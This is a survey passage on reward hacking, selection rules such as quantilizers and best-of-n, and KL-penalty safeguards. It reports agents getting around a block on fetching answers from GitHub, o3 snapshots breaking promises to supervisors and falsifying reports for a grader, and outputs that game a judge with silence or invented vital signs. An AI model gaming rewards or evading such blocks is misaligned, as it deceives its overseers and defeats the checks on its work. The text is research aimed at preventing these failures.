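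These results are extreme in that nobody had found better ones, but they are also what the researchers wanted. The programs had to pass validity checks to earn any reward, and experts or competition organizers reviewed the solutions. The trained weights also have no use after the problem is solved, so bad behavior learned in training need not carry over to other queries. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the training compute by training only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a much larger model writes the solutions without further training.

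### Exploits that appear late in training

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes new exploits that emerged while Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding agent to fix bugs in real software projects. The tasks come from GitHub, where the project's later history already contains the correct fix, and earlier work had shown that agents could read it there. Before training, the team removed the later history and the links to the online copy. In the later stages of RL, agents got around this by reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading a fresh copy with the answer in it.

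Agents need the network to install software and read documentation, so the team couldn't cut it off. Instead they blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent why. With the blocker in place, the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130 during training, which the team describes as an emerging ability to do long tasks. They inspected runs by hand and report that the blocker effectively eliminated the exploits.

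Both versions of the run selected on passing tests. Selection favored agents that took an easy route to the answer when one was open, and longer work on the problem when that route was closed. The rule is narrow, though, and manual inspection catches only the shortcuts inspectors recognize. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which also covers training coding agents, warns that hardening the environment beforehand isn't enough, since better agents may find shortcuts nobody anticipated. It proposes monitoring the agents during training and reducing the reward when their actions match a high-risk pattern. This makes the monitor part of the proxy, so training may then favor shortcuts the monitor misses.

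### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn particular exploits or the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look alike in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tune two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents claim that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. Neither style is better, and the documents never describe a model following either preference. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whose preference they follow.

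Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots of an RL run for OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models leaned further toward the grader as training went on, whether the alternative was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less over training when the documents set two of those alternatives against each other, so it's unlikely that the trend toward the grader only reflects later snapshots being better at absorbing the documents.

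They also tested a case with higher stakes than code style, in which the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

| Snapshot | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
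| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted, so the late snapshot went against its developer's stated wishes when it did what it believed the grader wanted, as it mostly did. The gap also widened in a second test, in which an agent can falsify a report.

The trend was strong on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why. As a side effect, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much less common in the early snapshot, probably because they contain so much about honesty. These snapshots had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the released o3.

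Training models to hack their rewards makes them shift further toward the grader's preferred style. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained this way. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

The tilt does not fully describe this behavior. A tilted model favors outputs that scored well under the reward it trained on. The late snapshot changed its behavior to suit a different reward, which it had read about but never trained on. In Millidge's terms, amortized training had produced something a little closer to a direct optimizer, which aims at whatever it infers the score to be.

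### Finding exploits before training does

Developers often look for faults in a proxy, such as an automatic judge, by having experts label a sample of the model's ordinary outputs. If an exploit makes up 0.1% of those outputs, a sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time. By the tilt formula, training at a low $\beta$ can then make that exploit the most common output.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose drawing the outputs to label from a different distribution. They consider a set of rewards close to the current judge's, any of which might be the true one. For each output, they take the highest probability that a tilt toward any of these rewards would give it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The method is called envelope sampling because the result is an upper envelope of the possible trained models. In practice,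 they train a model against the uncorrected judge, sample from it and keep its rarer outputs more often than its common ones. Experts label these samples, and the developers correct the judge before the real training begins.

In a simplified case, $K$ different exploits together make up a fraction $\epsilon$ of the base model's outputs. Finding them all takes on the order of $K \log K$ labels when sampling from the envelope and $(K/\epsilon) \log K$ when sampling from the base model. If exploits are 0.1% of the base model's outputs, sampling from the base model takes about a thousand times as many labels.

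One experiment used trivia questions where the user says they believe a wrong answer and the judge rewards agreement. The base model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting the model toward the judge with $\beta = 0.25$ raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary outputs still left the error above 33%. With 256 labels from the envelope instead, the error was 2.1%, lower than before training.

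In the other experiment, the researchers trained a small model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge favored notes that recorded vital signs, and some notes contained blood pressures and pulse rates that nobody had mentioned. The researchers had another model revise the judge's instructions using just eight labeled notes. When those eight notes came from ordinary outputs, 19.8% of the trained model's notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.6% before training. When the eight came from the envelope, the figure after training was 1.0%.

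In the clinical test, a language model stood in for the physicians. The theory assumes that training reaches the exact tilt. It also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which a developer usually can't verify. The samples come from one round of training against the faulty judge, so they may not include an exploit that emerges only after much longer training, such as the Qwen agents' return to GitHub.

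## Does the pretrained model keep search results close to normal behaviour?

The usual reason for expecting search to stay tame is its starting material. A language model learns from human writing, and it has to produce an output before anything can select that output. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A search can return only what the model proposes.
2. The model mostly proposes things that a person might write.
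3. Selection raises the probability of a rare output by a limited factor, at most $n$ for best-of-$n$ and $m^k$ for $k$ steps of best-of-$m$.
4. The results therefore stay close to what people normally do.

This anchoring argument explains why best-of-100 doesn't return strings of unrelated tokens. Its claim that search is confined to the model's proposals has held up fairly well for single answers, although AlphaEvolve's search programs already find objects that no language model wrote. Its conclusion that search results stay close to normal behaviour is much weaker, because the model may be able to write things that people hardly ever write.

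### What the base model can already reach

RL is a demanding test of this confinement because it changes the model's weights, and the new weights could in principle produce outputs that the old ones never would. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at math, programming and visual reasoning problems and measured pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but fewer with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at $k = 128$.

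Lucky guesses don't explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 grade-school problems it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On two competition problems, the base model assigned about as much probability to the RL model's solutions as it did to the more probable of its own. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise the whole pass@$k$ curve.

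Even when the base model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, keeping only the correct solutions moves the output distribution 6.9 nats from the base model's. A few nats of selection for correct solutions could therefore produce most of these gains, even if real training moves the model further.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked which individual questions each model could solve, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Their main test case was ProRL, a 2025 recipe for unusually long RL runs that periodically resets the reference model. ProRL's developers had reported that models trained this way can beat the base model even at large $k$. Four of those developers also worked on this study. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved.

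With one attempt per puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles and the base model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved all of them. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three tasks, however, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, so prolonged training sometimes reaches solutions that the base model almost never produces.

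### Sharpening without a reward

If RL mostly makes probable solutions more probable, a developer should be able to get the same effect without any reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling from what they call the power distribution:

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, the value they used, a reply that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature similarly favors likely tokens, but it adjusts each token separately, while the power distribution works on whole replies. The power distribution therefore favors a token that leads to one very probable continuation over a token that leads to many improbable ones.

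Computing the sum over all replies is impossible, so the algorithm uses an old statistical method that needs only ratios of probabilities. The model writes a block of text. The algorithm then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending mainly on how probable it is compared with the old one. It does this ten times per block. The whole process takes about nine times as much computation as writing the reply once.

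| Benchmark (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL on math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovers 87% of the RL gain on competition math, and low temperature alone recovers 67%. The paper's largest lead over RL is almost 60 points, on programming with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, but the lead is that large partly because RL had made that model worse at programming.

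Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show how this relates to RL with a KL penalty. If the reward is the model's own log-probability, the exponential tilt becomes

$$p(y)\,e^{\log p(y)/\beta} = p(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

before rescaling. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ therefore aims at the same distribution as RL with $\beta = 1/3$ and a reward for being probable. Whether this helps on the real task depends on how well probability and correctness go together.

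Later work made the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues) replaces the repeated rewriting with an estimate of how good each token's continuations will be. This cuts the delay more than tenfold and still matches or beats RL on a single attempt. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only where the model is uncertain and reports speedups of up to 12.6 times.

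### Where sharpening stops working

Power sampling no longer matches RL on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American math competition. RL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling did no better than always taking the most probable token, and on long solutions it produced more repetition and more replies with no final answer.

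They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35% by itself. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made accuracy much worse, so the choice of position matters. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, while the base and RL models each solved about 61%. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove RL creates solutions the base model could never reach.

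*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tests the two explanations in the same training setup, changing only the objective. Training for correct answers improved results steadily, including pass@$k$. Training a 3-billion-parameter model to maximize the probability of its replies raised its competition math score to 63.5%, then lowered it to 19.6%. The score fell because every added token lowers a reply's total probability, so the most probable replies are too short. Sharpening works when it stops early, and a sampler that uses little compute stops early because it can't optimize very well.

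Agents that use tools may depart further from their base models. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) found that the RL-trained agent's lead over the base agent grew as both got more attempts, the opposite of the pattern in math. This can happen when tasks have many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. A test with 1,000 attempts is very unlikely to show a success, but during RL the agent can learn the steps from easier tasks and then combine them.

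This debate is therefore partly about how small a probability counts as zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would contain a correct solution if $k$ were astronomically large. For safety, it matters more how rare an output can be before selection stops finding it, and the evidence for anchoring is less reassuring there. RL made correct graph colorings, once an occasional answer, the standard one, and with a weak KL penalty it can do the same for a rare exploit.

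### Is the model's distribution safe to select from?

The anchoring argument also assumes that the model's proposals are mostly harmless. Adam Jermyn questions this in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution. The obvious way to get such a distribution is to train a model on human writing and prompt it to describe how a good person would do the task. A single sample is then about as safe and as useful as a random person who thinks of themselves as good.

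Selection is meant to make the output more useful. In biology research, the top samples may describe the work of a biologist more capable than any now alive, or of a real biologist on the best day of their career. They may also come from a very different character that the model can imitate, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. The training text contains many stories about such AIs.

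Suppose one draft in a million imitates the deceptive AI and always contains an outstanding plan, while human-like drafts contain an equally good plan once in ten million. About 91% of the outstanding plans then come from drafts that imitate the deceptive AI. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts makes any kind of draft at most 1,000 times more likely, so the chosen draft would still imitate the deceptive AI at most 0.1% of the time. That limit gives real protection here, but it also makes the search unlikely to find an outstanding human plan. Jermyn concludes that selecting from a generative model adds danger about as fast as it adds capability, and that a developer who wants more capability might as well train a larger model.

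One commenter replied that quantilizers were only meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behavior, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the statistics of filtering. Another suggested training the model on its best outputs, so that asking for fairly good research gradually produces better research and nobody has to ask for a one-in-a-million biologist. Jermyn still worried that there could be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous model. Labs now do something like this whenever they run a search on a model that has been through RL, so the proposals come from a distribution that training has already moved away from human writing.

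### A tiny KL divergence and an enormous score

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty in RL can fail completely as a safeguard if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

Their proof constructs a bad policy directly. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the base probability that an output scores above $t$. Leave the relative probabilities of all outputs below $t$ alone, and scale up those above $t$ until together they have probability $c/t$. These outputs each score more than $t$, so they add at least $c$ to the average score. For large $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

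$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so this shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, while the gain in score stays at $c$ or more. Since $c$ can be any number, a policy can score arbitrarily high while staying arbitrarily close to the base model.

The table works this out for a Pareto tail with $\bar F(t) = t^{-2}$ and $c = 10$.

| Threshold $t$ | Base probability of a score above $t$ | New probability | Times as likely | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average score |
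|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 1 million | 0.001 | 20 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0001% | 100 million | 0.00002 | 20 |

If true quality has a light tail, the true result hardly changes, because at least 99% of the outputs still come from the base model and the rest score well only through error. The column of factors shows why best-of-$n$ is safer in this respect. Picking the best of 1,000 samples can't make any output 10,000 times as likely, whatever the tail looks like.

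The theorem shows that such policies exist, but RL may never find one. Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 replies from a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, a small gain for that much divergence. A pass/fail verifier can't have a heavy tail because its score has a maximum. The risk is greater for open-ended scores such as trading profits, and capping those scores would teach a trading agent to ignore very large gains and losses.

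Light-tailed error is enough for safety only if the error is independent of true quality. The paper gives a counterexample in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality but noisy only for mediocre outputs. The highest scores then all go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Such dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall with reward models whose errors may well have had light tails.

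### What an imitator cannot rule out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe a different gap, between a trusted person and a model that imitates them. Developers would like to keep a policy close to the person, but they can only keep it close to the imitator. Suppose the person never presses a certain button and an otherwise perfect imitator presses it one time in a million. A policy that matches the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

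Their main theorem shows how an optimizer can use this gap. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might be generating the person's behavior. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, with length in bits, and loses weight when it predicts badly. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximizes the reward.
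3. The second program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions.
4. Both programs made the same predictions about everything so far, so the data can't favor one over the other. The second keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
5. When the event happens, a policy that starts maximizing the reward is at most about $\Delta$ bits from the imitator, for the rest of its life.

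If $\Delta$ is 30 bits, the whole switch uses 21 nats, whether the policy then takes ten actions or ten million. More training data barely helps. The imitator has seen more events, so the simplest unseen event has a slightly longer description, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Real language models are not ideal imitators, so one experiment used Mixtral, an open base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its allowed divergence on the first few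 silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence.

With 10 nats of KL divergence, the agent got most of the way to a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, though probably fewer than one in 22,000 ($e^{10}$) real conversations has such a teacher. GPT-3.5 chose the unoptimized teacher over the 20-nat one in 89% of comparisons. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silences, so a low KL divergence per token does not ensure that behaviour stays close to normal.

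The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior, and the imitator was slow to rule it out, but the experiment doesn't show that the highest-reward behavior is usually simple. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. If the true model is among those considered, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the person, but nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for language models.

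### Typical text can have unusual consequences

Even perfect closeness to human writing would only make the text typical, which doesn't rule out exploits. The Qwen coding agents reconnected a project to GitHub and downloaded the answer using commands that programmers type every day. A base model gives those commands high probability, so a KL penalty would hardly discourage them, even though using them in that situation was an exploit.

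A sentence such as "I have approved the refund" is harmless in a story but costs money when an agent's software acts on it. If the same agent answers every customer, one ordinary sentence can have an effect that no single employee's sentence ever had. An agent can also take hundreds of steps that each look normal and reach a result that nobody has ever produced. The hybrid in the AIME experiment is a harmless example of a few choices having a large effect. The base model produced 96% of the hybrid's tokens, but the hybrid's solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's and nearly twice as likely to be right.

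One remedy is to penalize unusual consequences. Kwa and colleagues cite a proposal by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan to compare the situations that two policies lead to, rather than their actions. This would detect an agent that reaches unusual situations through ordinary actions. But it requires a description of the world that captures the important differences, and the heavy-tail theorem also applies to this kind of KL penalty.

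### The anchor can weaken as models improve

An exploit's base probability depends on how capable the model is. To cheat a test suite, a model has to produce text that reflects how the tests work and how to pass them without doing the task. A model that has learned little about graders will do this only by accident. A more capable model has learned from more code, documentation and reward-hacking papers, and can infer more about a particular grader from the task description.

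If this raises an exploit's probability from one in a million to one in 1,000, and the exploit always gets the top score, the best of 1,000 samples will contain it 63% of the time instead of 0.1%, with no increase in the number of samples. In RL with a KL penalty, the reward advantage needed for the exploit to dominate the model's outputs falls by half, from $13.8\beta$ to $6.9\beta$.

This is an argument rather than a measured trend, and some effects work against it. Better models solve more tasks as intended, so exploits offer less of an advantage, and safety training can make known exploits rarer. The closest theoretical support comes from Cohen and colleagues, who warn that if ideal imitation fails in this way, learning systems may come to fail in the same way as they become more careful and open-minded. Developers can at least sample from each new model and count how often it produces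 known exploits, since a count from an older model is weak evidence about the new one.

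## Can a softer selection rule keep the gains without the extremes?

If the base distribution can't keep search results ordinary by itself, developers can change the selection rule. A softer rule still favors outputs with high proxy scores but limits how much those scores count.

Jessica Taylor proposed an early rule of this kind, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to win money on the stock market, and which therefore disregards whether it causes a crash.

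### Drawing from the top fraction

A quantilizer ranks outputs by proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and samples one output from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. It samples from the whole base distribution at $q = 1$ and becomes an argmax over everything the model can write as $q$ approaches 0.

Every output above the cutoff has its base probability $p(y)$ divided by $q$, and every output below it gets zero. (An output that straddles the cutoff gets what is left over.) The new probability $Q(y)$ is therefore never more than $p(y)/q$. If $c(y)$ is the harm an output does, and is never negative, then

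$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y p(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]$$

Expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution. The proof doesn't depend on what $c$ is, so it covers harms nobody has thought of.

No other rule with this guarantee gets a higher average proxy score. The guarantee has to hold even if only one output is harmful, so the rule can't make any output more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before selection. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within that limit by making the highest-scoring outputs as likely as the limit allows and dropping the rest.

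In the online shop example, suppose a refund costs the shop \$80 and a promise of free shoes for life costs \$10,000. Without selection, the expected harm is then \$2.60 per reply.

| Rule | Honest replies | Refunds | False promises | Average predicted rating | Expected harm | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 97.99% | 2% | 0.01% | 3.81 | \$2.60 | – |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% | 4.22 | \$26 | \$26 |
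| Best of 10 | 81.6% | 18.3% | 0.1% | 4.21 | \$25 | \$26 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 0% | 99% | 1% | 4.70 | \$179 | \$260 |
| Best of 100 | 13.1% | 85.9% | 1.0% | 4.62 | \$168 | \$260 |

Best-of-$n$ has the same limit as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$, because it can't make any output more than $n$ times as likely, and the proof of the limit uses only that fact. The quantilizer selects slightly more strongly, since it always draws from the top fraction $q$ of outputs, while best-of-$n$ often returns something lower. The quantilizer's selection strength is $\log(1/q)$, which is up to one nat more than best-of-$n$'s.

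A quantilizer can use more compute without selecting harder, whereas best-of-$n$ selects harder with every extra draw. A developer can draw $N$ outputs and pick at random among the best $qN$. Each draw then has at most a $1/(qN)$ chance of being picked, so selection can multiply an output's probability by at most $1/q$, whether $N$ is a thousand or a million.

The table also shows that quantilizing fails at $q = 0.01$, where the top fraction contains no honest replies, so drawing from it at random doesn't help. The rule needs a top fraction that is mostly good, which a developer can check by reading samples from it.

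Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) describes the problem that best suits quantilization. The proxy measures one part of the true goal and misses another. We know only that the missed part turns out tolerably, on average, under the base distribution, which gives a guarantee for imitation but not for pure optimization. Varying $q$ gives the best available trade-offs between the proxy score and that guarantee.

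The guarantee is much less useful if ordinary behavior involves large losses that are offset by gains. If a human trader loses a million dollars on half of all days and makes slightly more on the other half, expected harm is half a million dollars a day. For a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, the guarantee then limits expected harm only to $50 million a day. MIRI lists this case among the design's weaknesses, along with its dependence on the choice of base distribution. The reference entry *Quantilization* still describes the method as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, although language models now supply a base distribution that anyone can sample from.

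### Weighting by score

Soft best-of-$n$ draws $n$ outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$, where $r_i$ is the output's proxy score. With a very small $\beta$ it nearly always picks the highest-scoring output, as best-of-$n$ does, and with a very large $\beta$ all $n$ outputs are almost equally likely to be picked.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that as $n$ grows, the result approaches the exponential tilt, the distribution that RL with a KL penalty of $\beta$ aims for. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

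$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

At $\beta = 0.2$, a thousand draws bring this below 0.04 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, it takes about 150,000.

The exploit in the earlier example makes up 0.1% of outputs and scores one point more than everything else. Best-of-$n$ returns it almost every time once $n$ is large enough. With soft best-of-$n$, the rate levels off at the exploit's share of the tilted distribution, which is 13% at $\beta = 0.2$.

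Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting instead of two. It picks the number of samples at random, as one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and returns the best. Averaging the best-of-$n$ density over that random number gives the winner's rank $u$ the density

$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule stays within 0.007 nats of the exponential tilt with the same average score. It can't make any output more than $\mu + 1$ times as likely, but selection pressure still increases with $\mu$, so someone has to decide how large $\mu$ should be.

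Their algorithm HedgeTune makes that decision using outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. For best-of-$n$ it solves

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the average true score at rank $u$. Raising $n$ slightly takes probability away from ranks below $e^{-1/n}$ and gives it to the ranks above. At $n = 100$ the dividing line is the 99th percentile. The equation holds when the outputs that gain probability are no better than the ones that lose it.

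In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of outputs. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-$n$ with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-$n$. When a proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best setting was no selection.

The weak point is getting enough true scores. To tune best-of-$n$ near $n = 1{,}000$, a developer needs to know how good the top 0.1% of outputs are, and a thousand labeled samples contain about one of those. The true result can also change direction more than once, so plotting the whole curve is safer than relying on a solution to the equation, which may be a minor peak or even a low point.

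QAlign (Faria and Smith, 2025) also aims for the exponential tilt, but by repeated rewriting. It works like power sampling, except that it keeps or rejects each new version based on its reward instead of the text's own probability. Running it longer brings the output closer to the tilted distribution rather than to the highest score. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) note in *Best-of-Tails* that QAlign uses significantly more compute than choosing among samples once, because it rewrites in sequence.

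### Coverage and linear weights

All these rules approximate the exponential tilt, which can multiply a rare output's probability enormously. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use weights that rise linearly instead.

Their argument starts from the proxy's average error. Let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true score under the base distribution. For any selected distribution $Q$, define

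$$C_Q = \sum_y \frac{Q(y)^2}{p(y)}$$

$C_Q$ is the average factor by which selection raises the probability of the outputs it returns. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among selected outputs is at most $\sqrt{C_Q}\,\epsilon$. For best-of-$n$, $C_Q$ can be as large as $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$, so this bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{n/2}\,\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, at about $n = 200$.

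For the ideal distribution, the same quantity measures coverage, or how readily the base model already produces good answers. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and the ideal is to choose evenly among its correct answers, $C$ is 20. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method, however much compute it uses, falls short of the ideal by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\epsilon$ on some problems. Best-of-$n$ can fall short by more, even with the best possible $n$, because $n$ has to be large enough to find good answers and small enough to avoid overrated ones.

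Their algorithm, called inference-time pessimism, therefore penalizes $C_Q$ directly. This is the same as penalizing the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. It works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ outputs and score them.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the weights $\max\{0, (r - t)/\beta\}$ average 1.
3. Go through the outputs and accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight.
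4. Return the first one accepted.

The same exploit, at 0.1% of outputs and one point above the rest, shows how different the two kinds of weight are.

| $\beta$ | Share of exploits with exponential weights | Share with linear weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 2.1% |

The selection rule treats an excellent answer the same way if it is just as rare and scores just as high. At $\beta = 0.05$, linear weights return such an answer only 2.1% of the time.

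With the right $\beta$, the method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, and for any fixed $\beta$ the guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows. The right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\epsilon$, which a developer usually doesn't know. In a test on grade-school math with a small reward model, taking the best of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a better reward model, both raised it by 12% to 13%. The setup gave pessimism an advantage, because it used the best $\beta$ for each case while best-of-$n$ had to use all 8,192 samples.

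### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider linear weights too conservative because the weights hold back every high-scoring answer, even when the reward model is unlikely to be wrong about it. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar.

One method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it has seen, so the method subtracts a multiple of the network's error from the proxy score and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. This reverses curiosity, an RL technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly.

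They tested caution on three sets of problems after training the small network only on grade-school math. The table shows the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection by | Grade-school math | Competition math | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
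| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and taking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. Formatting may be part of the reason. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first.

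Caution depends on the small network predicting the reward model's activations poorly on unfamiliar answers. Versions that predicted the activations more accurately were generally worse at selecting answers, apparently because they also predicted well on unusual ones. The rule also still picks the answer with the highest score, although the score is corrected. With many more than 512 samples, it could find answers that the network predicts well but the reward model still overrates.

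### Adjusting the rule to each question

Exponential weights do better on some questions and linear weights on others, so Hsu and colleagues adjust the rule to each question. Their weights have the form

$$\left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\frac{r}{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

which approaches $e^{r/\beta}$ as $\alpha$ goes to 1 and is linear at $\alpha = 2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score of 1 gets 148 times the weight of a score of 0.5 with exponential weights, 2.9 times at $\alpha = 1.5$, and 1.8 times at $\alpha = 2$.

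The method uses the top scores to estimate how densely answers cluster near the maximum. If many answers score near it, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail, the method moves toward linear weights. If few do, it moves toward exponential weights, because linear weights would seldom pick a rare good answer. In tests with up to 1,024 samples, the method reached higher true scores than linear weights and mostly avoided the decline seen with best-of-$n$. The estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

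This approach uses only proxy scores. If two reward models produce the same pattern of scores, the rule will select equally hard with both, even if the few top-scoring answers are excellent under one and exploits under the other. This is a problem for large searches because they find rare exploits with top scores.

### How much the soft rules gain over best-of-n

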